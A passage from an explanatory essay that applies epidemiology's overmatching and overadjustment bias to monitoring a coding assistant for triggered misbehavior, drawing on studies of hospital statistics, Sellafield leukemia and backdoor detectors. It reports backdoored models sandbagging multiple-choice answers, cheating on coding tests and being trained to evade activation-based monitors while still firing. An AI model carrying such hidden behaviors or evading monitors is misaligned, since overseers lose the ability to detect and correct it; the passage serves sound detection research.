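An overseer who compares the response with a reference case that skipped the same number of steps subtracts the flaws from those steps. The term ab cancels, leaving only c. Matching also removes some noise, because the number of skipped steps varies by chance even without a trigger. Let p be the share of σ² that comes from this variation. With k reference cases, the shift in standard units is

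- Ignoring effort: (c + ab) / √(σ²(1 + 1/k))
- Matching on effort: c / √((1 − p)σ²(1 + 1/k))

In the running example, Δ is 3 and σ is 1. Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, so that two of the three extra flaws come from skipped steps, and suppose skipped steps also account for half of σ². With one reference case, matching on effort lowers the shift from 2.12 to 1, and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 42% to about 9%.

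Adding more reference cases can't restore the detection rate lost by matching on effort. With four reference cases, the detection rate is 64% if the overseer ignores effort and 14% if the overseer matches on it. With an unlimited number, the rates are 75% and 18%. Schisterman and colleagues make the same point about epidemiology, where a larger sample doesn't reduce overadjustment bias.

Matching on a mediator improves detection only if it removes enough noise to make up for the lost signal. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the condition

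c / (c + ab) > √(1 − p)

The left side is the share of the shift that bypasses the mediator. If the mediator accounts for half of the noise, at least 71% of the shift has to bypass it for matching to help. In the example only a third does, so matching would help only if effort accounted for more than 89% of the noise. The condition doesn't depend on the number of reference cases.

The trade-off is more favorable for an overseer who uses the population norm. Smit and colleagues discuss a related case in epidemiology, where an investigator has no measurement of a confounder from before the exposure, only a later variable that both the confounder and the exposure influence. Adjusting for that variable removes some confounding but introduces overadjustment bias, and they urge extreme caution. For the coding assistant, response length could be such a variable, because harder tasks need more code.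 With τ = 3 and σ = 1, the total variance is 10. If adjusting for length reduces it to 2.8 but also removes one of the three flaws from the comparison, the detection rate rises from 8% to 13%. However, comparing against a single reference case for the same request, without matching on length, detects 42%, because it removes the difference in difficulty without adjusting for length.

### Isn't flagging a matter of classification?

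The overseer only needs to sort responses into suspicious and ordinary ones, which doesn't require estimating a causal effect. A classifier can therefore use any feature that helps, including confounders and mediators. This is a reason to include the mediator in the monitor score, but not to match on it.

The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations if the trigger is present divided by their probability if it is absent. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other score has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. Let m be the number of steps the response skipped minus the number its reference case skipped, and let y be the same difference in flaws. If p₁ is the probability with the trigger and p₀ the probability without it, the ratio has two factors:

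p₁(m, y) / p₀(m, y) = [p₁(m) / p₀(m)] × [p₁(y | m) / p₀(y | m)]

The first factor is the evidence from effort alone, and the second is the evidence the flaws add once the overseer knows how much effort the assistant made. Matching on effort discards the first factor and keeps the second.

In the example, the trigger shifts m by 2 standard deviations. After the overseer subtracts the flaws that the skipped steps explain, the trigger shifts the remaining difference in flaws by 1. These two pieces of evidence are independent, so together they give a shift of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 and a detection rate of 46%. Ignoring effort does slightly worse, with a shift of 2.12 and a detection rate of 42%. The likelihood ratio here rises with m + y, so the overseer can count each extra skipped step as one more flaw.

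To choose these weights, the overseer needs to know roughly how the trigger works. If the trigger adds all three flaws directly and leaves effort alone, m + y detects only 16% of affected responses. An overseer who doesn't know the mechanism can set one threshold for m and another for the flaws that effort doesn't explain, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The table compares detection rates at about 1% false alarms overall and includes one reference case. The likelihood ratio column uses the correct weights for each row.

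| Flaws added through effort | Flaws added directly | Ignore effort | Match on effort | Likelihood ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 42% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 42% | 37% | 46% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 9% | 46% | 32% |
| 3 | 0 | 42% | 1% | 75% | 67% |

Matching on effort gives the best result in the first row and the worst in the last, where it flags affected responses no more often than ordinary ones. Using two thresholds never gives the best result but never fails completely. If the overseer can't tell which row applies, either ignoring effort or using two thresholds is safer than matching on effort.

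Some detectors rely on a mediator alone. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) checks a model's internal state for misbehavior before the model writes anything. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the detector measures how much the internal state changes from each layer to the next. It compares these changes with those for 200 ordinary prompts and blocks the response if the combined difference is too large.

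The internal state lies on the path from the prompt to the response, so an overseer who matched on it would discard the evidence this method uses. In tests with planted backdoors, the method cut the attacks' average success rate to below 1% on two of four models, with false-alarm rates of about 15%. It was less reliable when the researchers trained backdoors to avoid it. Under the strongest training pressure, one kind of attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Scoring the finished response as well might catch some of those attacks, since the attacker would have to disguise both the internal state and the response.

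### When matching exaggerates or reverses an effect

Researchers have often assumed that controlling for a mediator makes an effect look smaller. Schisterman and colleagues wrote that the result would "typically be a null-biased estimate", meaning one too close to zero. *Consideration of overadjustment bias in guidelines and tools for systematic reviews* (2023) also describes this as the likely result. If the bias were always toward zero, a matched comparison might miss misbehavior, but an overseer could rely on it never to overstate it.

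Smit and colleagues show that the bias can go in any direction. Controlling for a mediator removes the effect that passes through it, so the direction of the bias depends on whether that effect and the remaining effect have the same sign. The table applies their rule to changes in the number of flaws.

| Change through the mediator | Change by other paths | True total | Difference after matching | Result |
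|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 | Too small |
| +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 | Hidden completely |
| −2 | +3 | +1 | +3 | Exaggerated |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | −1 | Reversed |

Their example is a simulation of how education affects the risk of breast cancer. In it, women with more education are less likely to smoke, and smoking raises the risk, so education lowers the risk through smoking. Through all other paths combined, education raises the risk by slightly more, for a total effect of 2 percentage points. After adjusting for smoking, as many studies do by default, the estimated increase is 13 points. An investigator would conclude that education is strongly associated with breast cancer, even though its total effect is close to zero.

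The simulation shows that a large exaggeration is possible, but not how common it is. Smit and colleagues chose a simple structure for teaching and agree that the bias will often be toward zero. Their rule assumes that each effect has a consistent direction and that the exposure doesn't change how the mediator affects the outcome. It works for differences in risk or in average flaw counts, but not always for odds ratios, which can change after adjustment even when the adjusted variable is neither a confounder nor a mediator.

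An exaggerated difference can help an overseer detect misbehavior. In the third row of the table, matching raises the detection rate from 5% to 75%, with the same σ, p and single reference case as before. False alarms don't increase, because without the trigger neither path has any effect. But a team that reported three extra flaws per response would be reporting three times the actual harm. In the last row, matching makes the affected response look safer than normal. An overseer who flags only high scores would detect 18% of such responses without matching and less than 0.1% with it.

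A mediator can also be a collider, which adds a second bias. Suppose a more ambitious design makes a login page longer and adds flaws, while the trigger makes the assistant write less code. If a triggered response is as long as an ordinary one, its design was probably more ambitious. An overseer who matches on length would then find more flaws in the triggered response, even if the trigger added none directly. In Smit and colleagues' simulation, an unmeasured common cause of smoking and cancer pushed the adjusted estimate even further from the true effect. They note that the two biases could partly cancel in other cases.

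Min and colleagues' results on prompt injection look like a real example of exaggeration. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. The researchers compared the detector's score for each of 100 emails and 100 coding questions with its score after they inserted an instruction to do a different task. The detector flagged every injected version in all eight combinations of model and type of material, with false-alarm rates of 13% to 19%.

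Because the inserted instruction makes the text longer, Min and colleagues checked whether length alone could explain the higher scores. They found that longer insertions raised the score by less. They then calculated the effect of the injection after controlling for length. Both sets of figures below are Cohen's d, the average difference between paired scores in standard deviations.

| Model | Material | Correlation between added length and rise in score | Effect before controlling for length | Effect after controlling for length |
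|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Email | −0.17 | 2.33 | 3.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | Code | −0.63 | 1.36 | 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Email | −0.54 | 1.45 | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | −0.67 | 1.87 | 8.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Email | −0.21 | 3.05 | 4.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Code | −0.45 | 3.11 | 6.89 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Email | −0.52 | 1.41 | 5.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Code | −0.62 | 1.47 | 7.17 |

The effect grows by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2, although the main text gives a range of three to seven. This appears to fit Smit and colleagues' rule because the injection adds length, which seems to lower the score, while everything else about the injection raises it. Removing the path through length would therefore exaggerate the total effect.

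But all eight adjusted figures match what a straight-line regression would predict for an injection that adds no text, and no such injection exists. The figures also imply that zero added text is about 6.7 standard deviations below the average, far outside the data. The added length varied by only about 15% of its average, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen at a length of zero.

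The correlation may not reflect an effect of length either, because the inserted instructions also differed in content, and the shorter ones may have been more disruptive. Longer insertions didn't produce larger rises within this narrow range. But the results don't show how much inserting the same amount of harmless text would raise the score, and answering this question requires that placebo edit. The unadjusted effects are more relevant for judging the detector, because a real injection always adds text.

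### Hospitals and their complications

Hospital regulators face the same problem when they compare death rates. Some hospitals treat sicker patients, so a fair comparison has to adjust for how ill the patients were. But if a hospital causes infections and the regulator adjusts for them, the comparison no longer counts the resulting deaths against the hospital.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 similar patients, whose risk of death is 5% without an infection and 25% with one. The first hospital infects 4% of its patients and has 58 deaths. The second infects 20% and has 90 deaths. If a regulator compares infected patients only with infected patients, and uninfected patients only with uninfected patients, the hospitals look equally good.

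Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, tries to avoid this. Its measures should adjust for conditions patients had when they arrived, but not for those that developed in the hospital and may be due to poor care. Hospital bills didn't always distinguish the two, as Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims*. If a diagnosis appeared only on the bill for the current stay and could have been a complication of care, Medicare left it out of the adjustment. This protected against overadjustment but also discarded information about how sick patients were on arrival.

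Since 2007, most hospitals have had to mark whether each condition was present on admission. Triche and colleagues tested how using these marks affects risk predictions, with data from July 2015 to June 2018. For 491,366 heart attack admissions, the marks raised the average number of existing conditions in the model from 6.5 to 7.1 per patient. The C statistic, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, rose from 0.728 to 0.774. The marks barely changed predictions of which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days.

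A better C statistic doesn't prove that an adjustment is fair, because adding complications that the hospital caused would probably improve the statistic too. The case for the new marks depends on hospitals honestly reporting when the conditions began. Triche and colleagues didn't check this, but they cite an earlier study in which the marks were consistent with medical records in 74.3% of cases.

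An overseer of a coding assistant can record the time of each feature more reliably. Flaws already in a customer's files when the assistant starts work are like conditions present on admission, and *SWE-chat*'s scan before each commit separates them from new flaws. To judge a long session, the overseer should use the scan from before the first request, because later scans include flaws the assistant added.

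Mortality statistics for English hospitals show another way adjustment can go wrong. A standardized mortality ratio is a hospital's deaths divided by the number a statistical model predicts for its patients, multiplied by 100. In *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) examined a widely published version of this ratio and warned of the "constant risk fallacy", the mistaken assumption that a recorded feature means the same level of risk in every hospital.

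They illustrate it with two imaginary hospitals with identical patients, identical care and 1,500 deaths each. One records its patients' other illnesses accurately, so the model predicts 1,500 deaths and the hospital's ratio is 100. The other leaves many illnesses out of its records, so its patients look healthier than they are. The model predicts only 743 deaths for it, and its ratio is 202. An unadjusted comparison would have correctly shown that the hospitals were the same.

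The same thing could happen if an overseer adjusted for the assistant's own rating of a task's difficulty. Suppose each point on the scale predicts one more flaw. If the trigger makes the assistant rate tasks two points too high, the expected count rises by two, and two of the three extra flaws seem normal. If it makes the assistant rate tasks two points too low, the expected count falls by two, and the three extra flaws look like five.

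Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether a recorded value would change if the patient went to a different hospital. The patient's age would stay the same, but the list of recorded illnesses might change. An overseer can similarly ask whether a feature would change if another model handled the same request. The customer's choice of programming language would stay the same, but the length of the response and a self-rated difficulty score would probably change.

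They also tested whether risk factors predicted death equally well in four hospitals. At all four, emergency patients had higher odds of death than the model allowed for, by 38% to 355%. One possible reason for the variation was that some hospitals admitted people with minor problems as emergencies, which would make emergency patients there look safer. For recorded illnesses, the differences between hospitals shrank as record-keeping became more complete, which supports the idea that the records were at fault. But the last dataset covered only seven months, so it was also less able to reveal a difference.

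A difference in risk can also be a sign of bad care, and the statistical test can't distinguish bad care from a difference in record-keeping. The figure of 355% came from Mid Staffordshire, where in 2009 the Healthcare Commission, then England's health regulator, reported serious failures in emergency care. The ratios were an unreliable guide to quality, as Mohammed and colleagues argued, but an unreliable ratio can still point to a real problem. If difficulty predicts far more flaws than usual when the region is mentioned, an overseer should check whether the trigger mainly affects hard tasks before blaming the difficulty scale.

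Choosing controls from the same hospital as the cases can cause overadjustment even if nobody adjusts for the hospital afterward. Mansournia and colleagues describe a study of deaths before birth in which the control for each death is the next surviving baby born in the same hospital. A problem in the pregnancy may lead the mother to choose a particular hospital, and the hospital can affect whether the baby survives, so the hospital is a mediator. Matching on it hides any effect of the problem that passes through the choice of hospital. Adjusting for the hospital in the analysis would leave this error in place, although adjusting for the matched feature does correct the bias from matching on a confounder.

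To undo the matching, investigators would need to know how many births each hospital had on each date, so they could weight each observation correctly. Mansournia and colleagues note that such data are often missing or unreliable. An overseer with complete logs would have the equivalent counts. Suppose the team matched flagged responses with unflagged ones that used the same software library, and later learned that the trigger affects the choice of library. If the logs contain 2,000 unflagged responses with the outdated library and 98,000 with other libraries, and the team sampled 500 of each, it can weight each response in the first group by 4 and each in the second by 196. This restores the original mix of libraries, so the comparison again includes the flaws that came from choosing the outdated one.

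## What happens when the reference case shares the suspected cause?

If the reference case shares the suspected cause, both sides of the comparison include its effect, which cancels out. Suppose an epidemiologist tests whether salty food causes stomach cancer by comparing each patient with a healthy sibling. Siblings are good controls for many purposes, but those who grew up together probably ate about the same amount of salt. If they did, salt can't explain why only one of them fell ill, so the comparison can't show whether salt causes the cancer.

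This form of overmatching can occur without a mediator. Here it occurs because the siblings' home determines their diet. The home existed long before the cancer, so checking the order of events would not have warned the epidemiologist.

### Discordant pairs

Epidemiologists call a matched pair discordant if its members differ in exposure and concordant if they don't. Only discordant pairs carry information about the effect of the exposure. The usual analysis takes a pair in which one person fell ill and calculates how likely it was to be that person rather than the other. Let ψ (psi) be the odds ratio, and let x₁ and x₂ be the exposures of the patient and the control, with 1 for exposed and 0 for unexposed. The probability is

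ψ^x₁ / (ψ^x₁ + ψ^x₂)

Suppose exactly one member of a matched pair has the disease, and ψ is the odds ratio for exposure. If only the patient was exposed, the probability that the patient is the one with the disease is ψ/(1 + ψ), which rises with ψ. If both were exposed, the probability is ψ/(2ψ), or one half, whatever the value of ψ. A concordant pair therefore provides no evidence about whether the exposure is harmful.

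Suppose the epidemiologist finds 100 pairs of siblings, and in 90 pairs both siblings eat the same diet. In seven of the other ten pairs only the patient eats salty food, and in three only the healthy sibling does. The estimated odds ratio is 7/3, or 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 9.0. If 50 of the 100 pairs differed in diet and split in the same proportion, the interval would be 1.3 to 4.3. More pairs would narrow the interval in either case, but they would not correct for matching on a mediator. If both siblings eat the same diet in every pair, the odds ratio can't be estimated, however many pairs there are.

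A study of childhood diarrhea in rural Kenya had this problem. In *The curse of dimensionality*, Meisner, Mooney and Rabinowitz (2019) reanalyzed its data on 73 sick children, each matched with a healthy child of the same sex, a similar age and the same or a nearby village. The original investigators had recorded hundreds of details about the children's contact with animals. Few pairs differed on many of these details, possibly because neighbors keep their animals in similar ways. All the families had animals at home, so the study could not show whether having animals matters. Meisner and colleagues point out that analysts can't undo a bad choice of matches the way they can drop a variable they should not have adjusted for.

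Overmatching can occur when a case and its control have the same recorded exposure, even if their true exposures differ. The UK's former Health Protection Agency reported on natural radiation and childhood cancer using controls matched approximately on place of birth. Some cases had the same estimated radiation exposure as their controls, especially for gamma rays. The analysis could not use any true differences in exposure that the estimates didn't record.

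### Leukemia at British Nuclear Fuels

The best-known example of lost contrast concerns workers at Sellafield, a British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) plant in northwest England that reprocesses nuclear fuel. *Cancer mortality and morbidity among workers at the Sellafield plant* (Douglas, Omar and Smith, 1994) followed all 14,282 people who worked there between 1947 and 1975. Their death rate from cancer was 4% below that of England and Wales, so a comparison with the national rate showed no excess. But among the workers exposed to radiation, those with higher accumulated doses were more likely to die of leukemia.

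In *Leukaemia and low dose radiation*, McGeoghegan and Binks estimate the size of the effect from a companion analysis of BNFL's workforce up to 1995. They excluded one type of leukemia that radiation is not known to cause. For Sellafield's radiation workers, the excess relative risk was 7.99 per sievert, meaning the leukemia death rate is multiplied by 1 + 7.99 × dose. A worker who accumulated 0.1 sieverts, about 13 years at the plant's average annual dose, would have 1.8 times the usual rate. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 29.5 per sievert. It is also lower than the figure from Douglas and colleagues, a difference McGeoghegan and Binks attribute to their longer follow-up.

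Marsh, Hutton and Binks (2002), in *Removal of radiation dose response effects*, describe a matched case-control study meant to clarify these results. It compared workers who had leukemia with workers who did not, matching them on variables that included sex, date of birth and date of entry into the industry. The analysis correctly accounted for the matching, yet the relation between dose and leukemia found in the cohort studies disappeared in the fitted models.

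Marsh and colleagues then examined how each matching variable related to dose, and concluded that date of entry had caused the problem. Doses at BNFL fell over the decades, so people who joined at about the same time accumulated similar doses. Matching them on date of entry therefore partly matched them on dose. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* also reports higher average cumulative doses among people hired before 1958 than among those hired later, in an international cohort of nuclear workers.

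Radiation can't change when someone was hired, so date of entry is not a mediator. It does predict the dose, and matching on it would be justified only if it also affected the risk of leukemia in some other way. McGeoghegan and Binks found no significant difference in mortality by year of joining, although there were too few leukemia deaths to rule out a difference in leukemia mortality. Matching on the site where people worked also makes doses more alike, because the average annual dose was 7.65 millisieverts at Sellafield and 2.49 at Springfields, another BNFL plant. But overall mortality differed between sites too, which McGeoghegan and Binks attribute to a general difference between the north and south of the UK. Matching on site therefore reduces the contrast in dose but removes a likely confounder.

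Dose is continuous, so few matched workers have exactly the same dose, but the loss of information is similar. If a matching variable accounts for a share R² of the variation in dose and has no effect on the disease, the study needs about 1/(1 − R²) times as many workers to reach the same precision, or four times as many when R² is 75%.

Marsh and colleagues also say that overmatching biased the estimate. In theory, matching on a variable that only predicts exposure makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the analysis is correct. Errors in the recorded doses could have caused the bias. Suppose the recorded doses have a variance of 5, of which 4 reflects true differences between workers and 1 is random error. The error reduces the estimated effect of dose to 4/5 of its true size. If matching on date of entry removes three quarters of the true variation, the true variance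 falls to 1 while the error variance stays at 1, and the estimate falls to half its true size. Even without this matching, allowing for errors in BNFL's records raised McGeoghegan and Binks's estimates by 14% to 20%.

The companion analysis included a case-control study, with controls matched on sex, site, date of birth and type of job but not on date of entry. For newly registered cases of leukemia across the company, which appear only in the case-control data, the excess relative risk was 3.33 per sievert. This is close to the 3.64 in the cohort analysis of deaths, as expected if date of entry had caused the disagreement between the two designs. But the confidence interval for the 3.33 estimate extends from below −2.81 to 13.25, so chance could also explain the disagreement.

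Möhner (2007), in *Risk of Lymphohematopoietic Malignancies in Uranium Miners*, raised a similar objection to a study of Czech miners that stratified the comparison group by length of employment. Longer employment normally goes with higher cumulative exposure.

The overseer of a coding assistant can make the same mistake by matching on dates. Suppose the company gives the assistant a new system prompt in March, and the overseer suspects that it leads to insecure code. To account for changes in customers' projects over the year, the overseer compares each response only with others from the same week. Responses from the same week almost always have the same prompt, so these comparisons can't show whether the new prompt made a difference. The overseer could instead adjust for the type of project and compare responses from before and after the change.

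### Rerunning a request that usually goes wrong

Rerunning a request has the same weakness, because each rerun contains the trigger and provides a contrast only when the trigger fails to take effect. If the trigger makes the assistant misbehave with probability p, a second response differs from a bad first response with probability 1 − p, which is 10% when p = 0.9. The Athlete Biological Passport fails in a similar way if an athlete doped throughout, since the athlete's baseline then reflects the doping.

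Karvonen and colleagues investigated a real example, in which Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function. It made this error so often that rerunning the prompt after a wrong explanation would produce a correct one only about 13% of the time. Renaming the misleading parameters in the prompt provided the contrast that reruns usually would not.

Averaging more reruns doesn't solve the problem. On average, the reruns contain a share p of the shift the overseer is looking for, which leaves a gap of (1 − p) times that shift. The table shows how often the overseer detects a bad response to the login request if misbehavior adds three flaws, σ is 1, and the threshold gives a 1% false alarm rate when no trigger is present.

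| Reference cases | One | Four | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns, trigger works 10% of the time | 38% | 54% | 65% |
| Reruns, trigger works 50% of the time | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Reruns, trigger works 90% of the time | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Requests with the trigger removed | 42% | 64% | 75% |

When the trigger works 90% of the time, extra reruns make detection worse. A single rerun has a one-in-ten chance of being free of misbehavior. If it is, the overseer has a fair chance of noticing the difference. The average of many reruns almost always contains about nine tenths of the shift, leaving little difference to notice.

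An overseer could look for the best response among the reruns instead. If each rerun misbehaves with probability p, the probability that at least one of k reruns is free of misbehavior is 1 − pᵏ. At p = 0.9, this is 65% with ten reruns and reaches 90% with 22. But the best of 22 ordinary responses will have unusually few flaws by chance, so the overseer would need a higher threshold for flagging a response, which lowers the detection rate.

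Even when reruns provide a contrast, they don't reveal its cause. By CrowdStrike's figures, about 73% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the Tibet prompt were not vulnerable, so an overseer who reran the prompt after a vulnerable response would usually get a better one. The same would happen about 81% of the time with a prompt that had no added words. The contrast shows that vulnerable code is not the model's usual response to the Tibet prompt, but not whether mentioning Tibet made vulnerable code more common.

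### Matching on a topic that is the trigger

Past requests can share the trigger too. Suppose the overseer searches the logs for the requests most similar to the login page and uses their responses as reference cases. The search will tend to return requests that mention the same region, because the mention makes them more similar. If a share s of the reference cases contains a trigger that always works, the average gap is (1 − s)Δ.

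Matching on something other than the region can also have this effect. In the earlier example of a million requests, customers mentioned the region in 6% of all requests but 40% of hard ones. If an overseer compares a hard request with other hard requests, 40% of the reference cases therefore contain the suspected trigger. If the trigger adds three flaws, a gap of only 1.8 remains. Even with unlimited reference cases and no other differences between hard requests, the detection rate falls from 75% to about 30%. If the overseer also matches on the customer's country, to allow for local programming habits, nearly all the reference cases may mention the region, and the gap approaches zero.

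An overseer who already suspects the region can fix this by matching on difficulty and using only reference requests that don't mention the region. An overseer with no particular cue in mind doesn't know which requests to exclude. If a request has 20 features, each equally likely to be the trigger, a reference case that shares 15 of them will contain the trigger at least 75% of the time. Closer matching removes more nuisance variation but makes an unknown trigger more likely to appear in both the request and its reference case.

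Some triggers require a combination of features, so a reference case can match some of them without containing the whole trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to favor redistribution of wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a position on policy. For this model, a policy question from a user who doesn't claim such a job is a useful reference because it shares the topic but lacks half of the trigger. A policy question from another user who claims to be a federal employee would be useless because it contains the whole trigger.

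### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for an overseer who doesn't know what triggers a model's hidden behavior. They build a second model that imitates the suspect model on ordinary requests, then look for requests on which the two differ. The second model is supposed to learn everything about the suspect model except the hidden behavior.

The method compares activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal state as it processes text. It begins with a public model, assumed to be clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Let hₗ(x) be the suspect's internal state at layer l after it reads prompt x, and let gₗ(x) be that of the reference model. Training adjusts the reference model to minimize the average squared distance between them over the N prompts:

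(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖gₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖²

The overseer then gives both models new prompts. One of the method's two scores adds up the distances between the two states. The other uses the angle between them and usually separates triggers from ordinary prompts more sharply:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − gₗ(x)·hₗ(x) / (‖gₗ(x)‖ ‖hₗ(x)‖)]

Each term is 0 when the two states point in the same direction. The score depends on the state at the end of the prompt, before the suspect writes anything, so randomness in sampling doesn't affect it. A trigger that works only some of the time can still raise the score.

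Haselhorst and colleagues tested suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Another language model wrote the prompts without being told about any trigger. It also rated how closely each group was related to each suspect's hidden behavior, so the researchers could check whether related groups ranked near the top. In the table, a ranking quality of 1 means a perfect order. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the angle score was above its average for benign prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its conditions.

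| Hidden behavior | Ranking quality | Random ranking | Score on trigger | Score on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors made by the researchers | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 7.0 to 204 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Four backdoors made by others | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 15 to 205 | 5.9 to 33 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 | 8.6 |
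| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Triggers score high, but an overseer who doesn't know the trigger can't test it directly. The ranking is more relevant in practice because it shows whether ordinary prompts near the trigger would attract attention. For example, one model quoted Voldemort when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only discussed Harry Potter also scored high, although they didn't set off the behavior. The ranking helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because there are no related topics to lead an overseer to it.

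The perfect ranking for cheating is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant, and the researchers acknowledge that the suspect's training concentrated on tasks with automated grading. The suspect may have differed from the reference on prompts about grading because of that training in general, even if it had not learned to cheat.

### When the reference learns the behavior

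The method depends on the hidden behavior being absent from the prompts used to train the reference. Haselhorst and colleagues state that if the anomalous computation also occurs on inputs common in ordinary data, the reference will learn it and the difference will vanish. They consider behavior without a narrow trigger outside the method's scope.

Even a small amount of contamination could be a problem, because a language model can learn to recognize many triggers. Suppose a share q of the training prompts contains the trigger, which shifts the suspect's internal state by D. A reference that could not recognize the trigger would minimize its error by shifting its own state by qD on every prompt. This would leave a difference of (1 − q)D on triggered prompts, just as reruns leave a gap of 1 − p. With enough examples, a reference that learned to recognize the trigger would reproduce the whole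 shift on triggered prompts alone, leaving no difference even if q were small.

This could easily happen with the model that answers multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. The ordinary multiple-choice group scored 12.7 standard deviations above the benign average. Haselhorst and colleagues note that an overseer can easily include such questions among the prompts to be scored. However, if many of them were also in the training set, the reference would learn to answer badly too. An overseer who wants to test a format for hidden behavior should therefore keep it out of the reference's training data.

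An attacker might also try to remove the contrast by making the suspect model resemble a clean one. The researchers simulated this with the Harry Potter backdoor by penalizing differences between the suspect's internal states and the public model's on prompts close to the trigger. A second version also penalized differences on ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked on every trigger, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. With the strongest penalty in the second version, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

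Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attack can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behavior. But with the weakest penalty in the same version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, so an overseer who read only the ten highest-ranking groups would have missed it. A backdoor that works half the time may be good enough for an attacker. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

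### Baselines from trusted examples

An overseer can also do without a second model and compare the suspect's internal state with its own states on examples known to be good. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this approach on models trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names associated with a character called Alice. When the prompt contained one of 16 names associated with Bob, the models used a faulty rule that only sometimes gave the right answer. The detectors learned from easy questions with names associated with Alice, then had to distinguish the two kinds of behavior on hard questions with names they had not seen.

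One common detector measures how far an internal state is from the average of the trusted examples, allowing for how much those examples normally vary. The trusted examples have to be free of the faulty behavior. Suppose the behavior shifts one measurement of the internal state by five standard deviations. With clean examples, a bad response is five standard deviations from the average. If 10% of the trusted examples contain the behavior, they pull the average toward the bad response and increase the spread, so the distance falls to 2.5 standard deviations. If half contain it, bad and ordinary responses are both 0.9 standard deviations from the average, in opposite directions, and the detector can no longer distinguish them.

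Johnston and colleagues kept Bob out of the trusted examples, so their results show how well the approach works with a clean baseline. Their best average AUC on Mistral 7B was 0.936, from a detector that also used unlabeled test examples. The same detector averaged 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors generally did better on arithmetic than on other subjects, where average results for Llama were all below 0.8 and often close to chance. No detector worked well on every model and task.

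Internal states can differ even when the answers match. When Bob's faulty rule leads to the right answer, an overseer who compares only answers will find no difference between him and Alice. On these questions, the best detector for Mistral still had an AUC of 0.926, nearly as high as the 0.964 on questions where the two characters disagreed. This helps an overseer who wants to catch bad reasoning before it produces a bad answer.

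A baseline that excludes the suspected cause can still differ from the test cases in other ways that make the comparison unfair. In an earlier version of the dataset, all normal prompts used the name Alice and all faulty ones used Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Detection became harder on most subjects when each character was given several names. The shift from easy to hard questions caused another mismatch in the science questions, where over 99% of the easy examples had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector could treat a normal response to a hard question as unusual just because the correct answer was different.

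### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If the reference is a second model, both models receive the same request, including the suspected trigger. The comparison can therefore show the trigger's effect only if the two models react to it differently. A model from the same company may have learned the same reaction from the same data, while an unrelated model may respond differently for many benign reasons.

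Haselhorst and colleagues faced both problems. Some of their suspect models had backdoors that disabled safety training, and the public reference model shared the same base but had separate instruction training. The two would have refused somewhat different requests even without a backdoor. The researchers argue that the differences were too concentrated on harmful requests to have arisen without tampering, but they have no formal test to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences.

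For Qwen2.5, the researchers trained the base version, which had no instruction training, to match the instruction-trained version on ordinary prompts. The two still differed sharply on topics that are politically sensitive in China. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the two versions of Llama 2, the same topics scored below the benign average, so instruction training probably doesn't always produce such a difference. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't show that anyone installed the behavior deliberately. The comparison also can't reveal censorship that both Qwen versions share, for example because they learned it from the same pretraining data. DeepSeek's weak signal could mean that the model has little censorship, or that its reference has some of the same censorship.

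A comparison of written responses can allow for the models' different habits by measuring how much each one changes when the cue is added. If A and B are the average flaw counts of the two models, the overseer calculates

(A with cue − A without cue) − (B with cue − B without cue)

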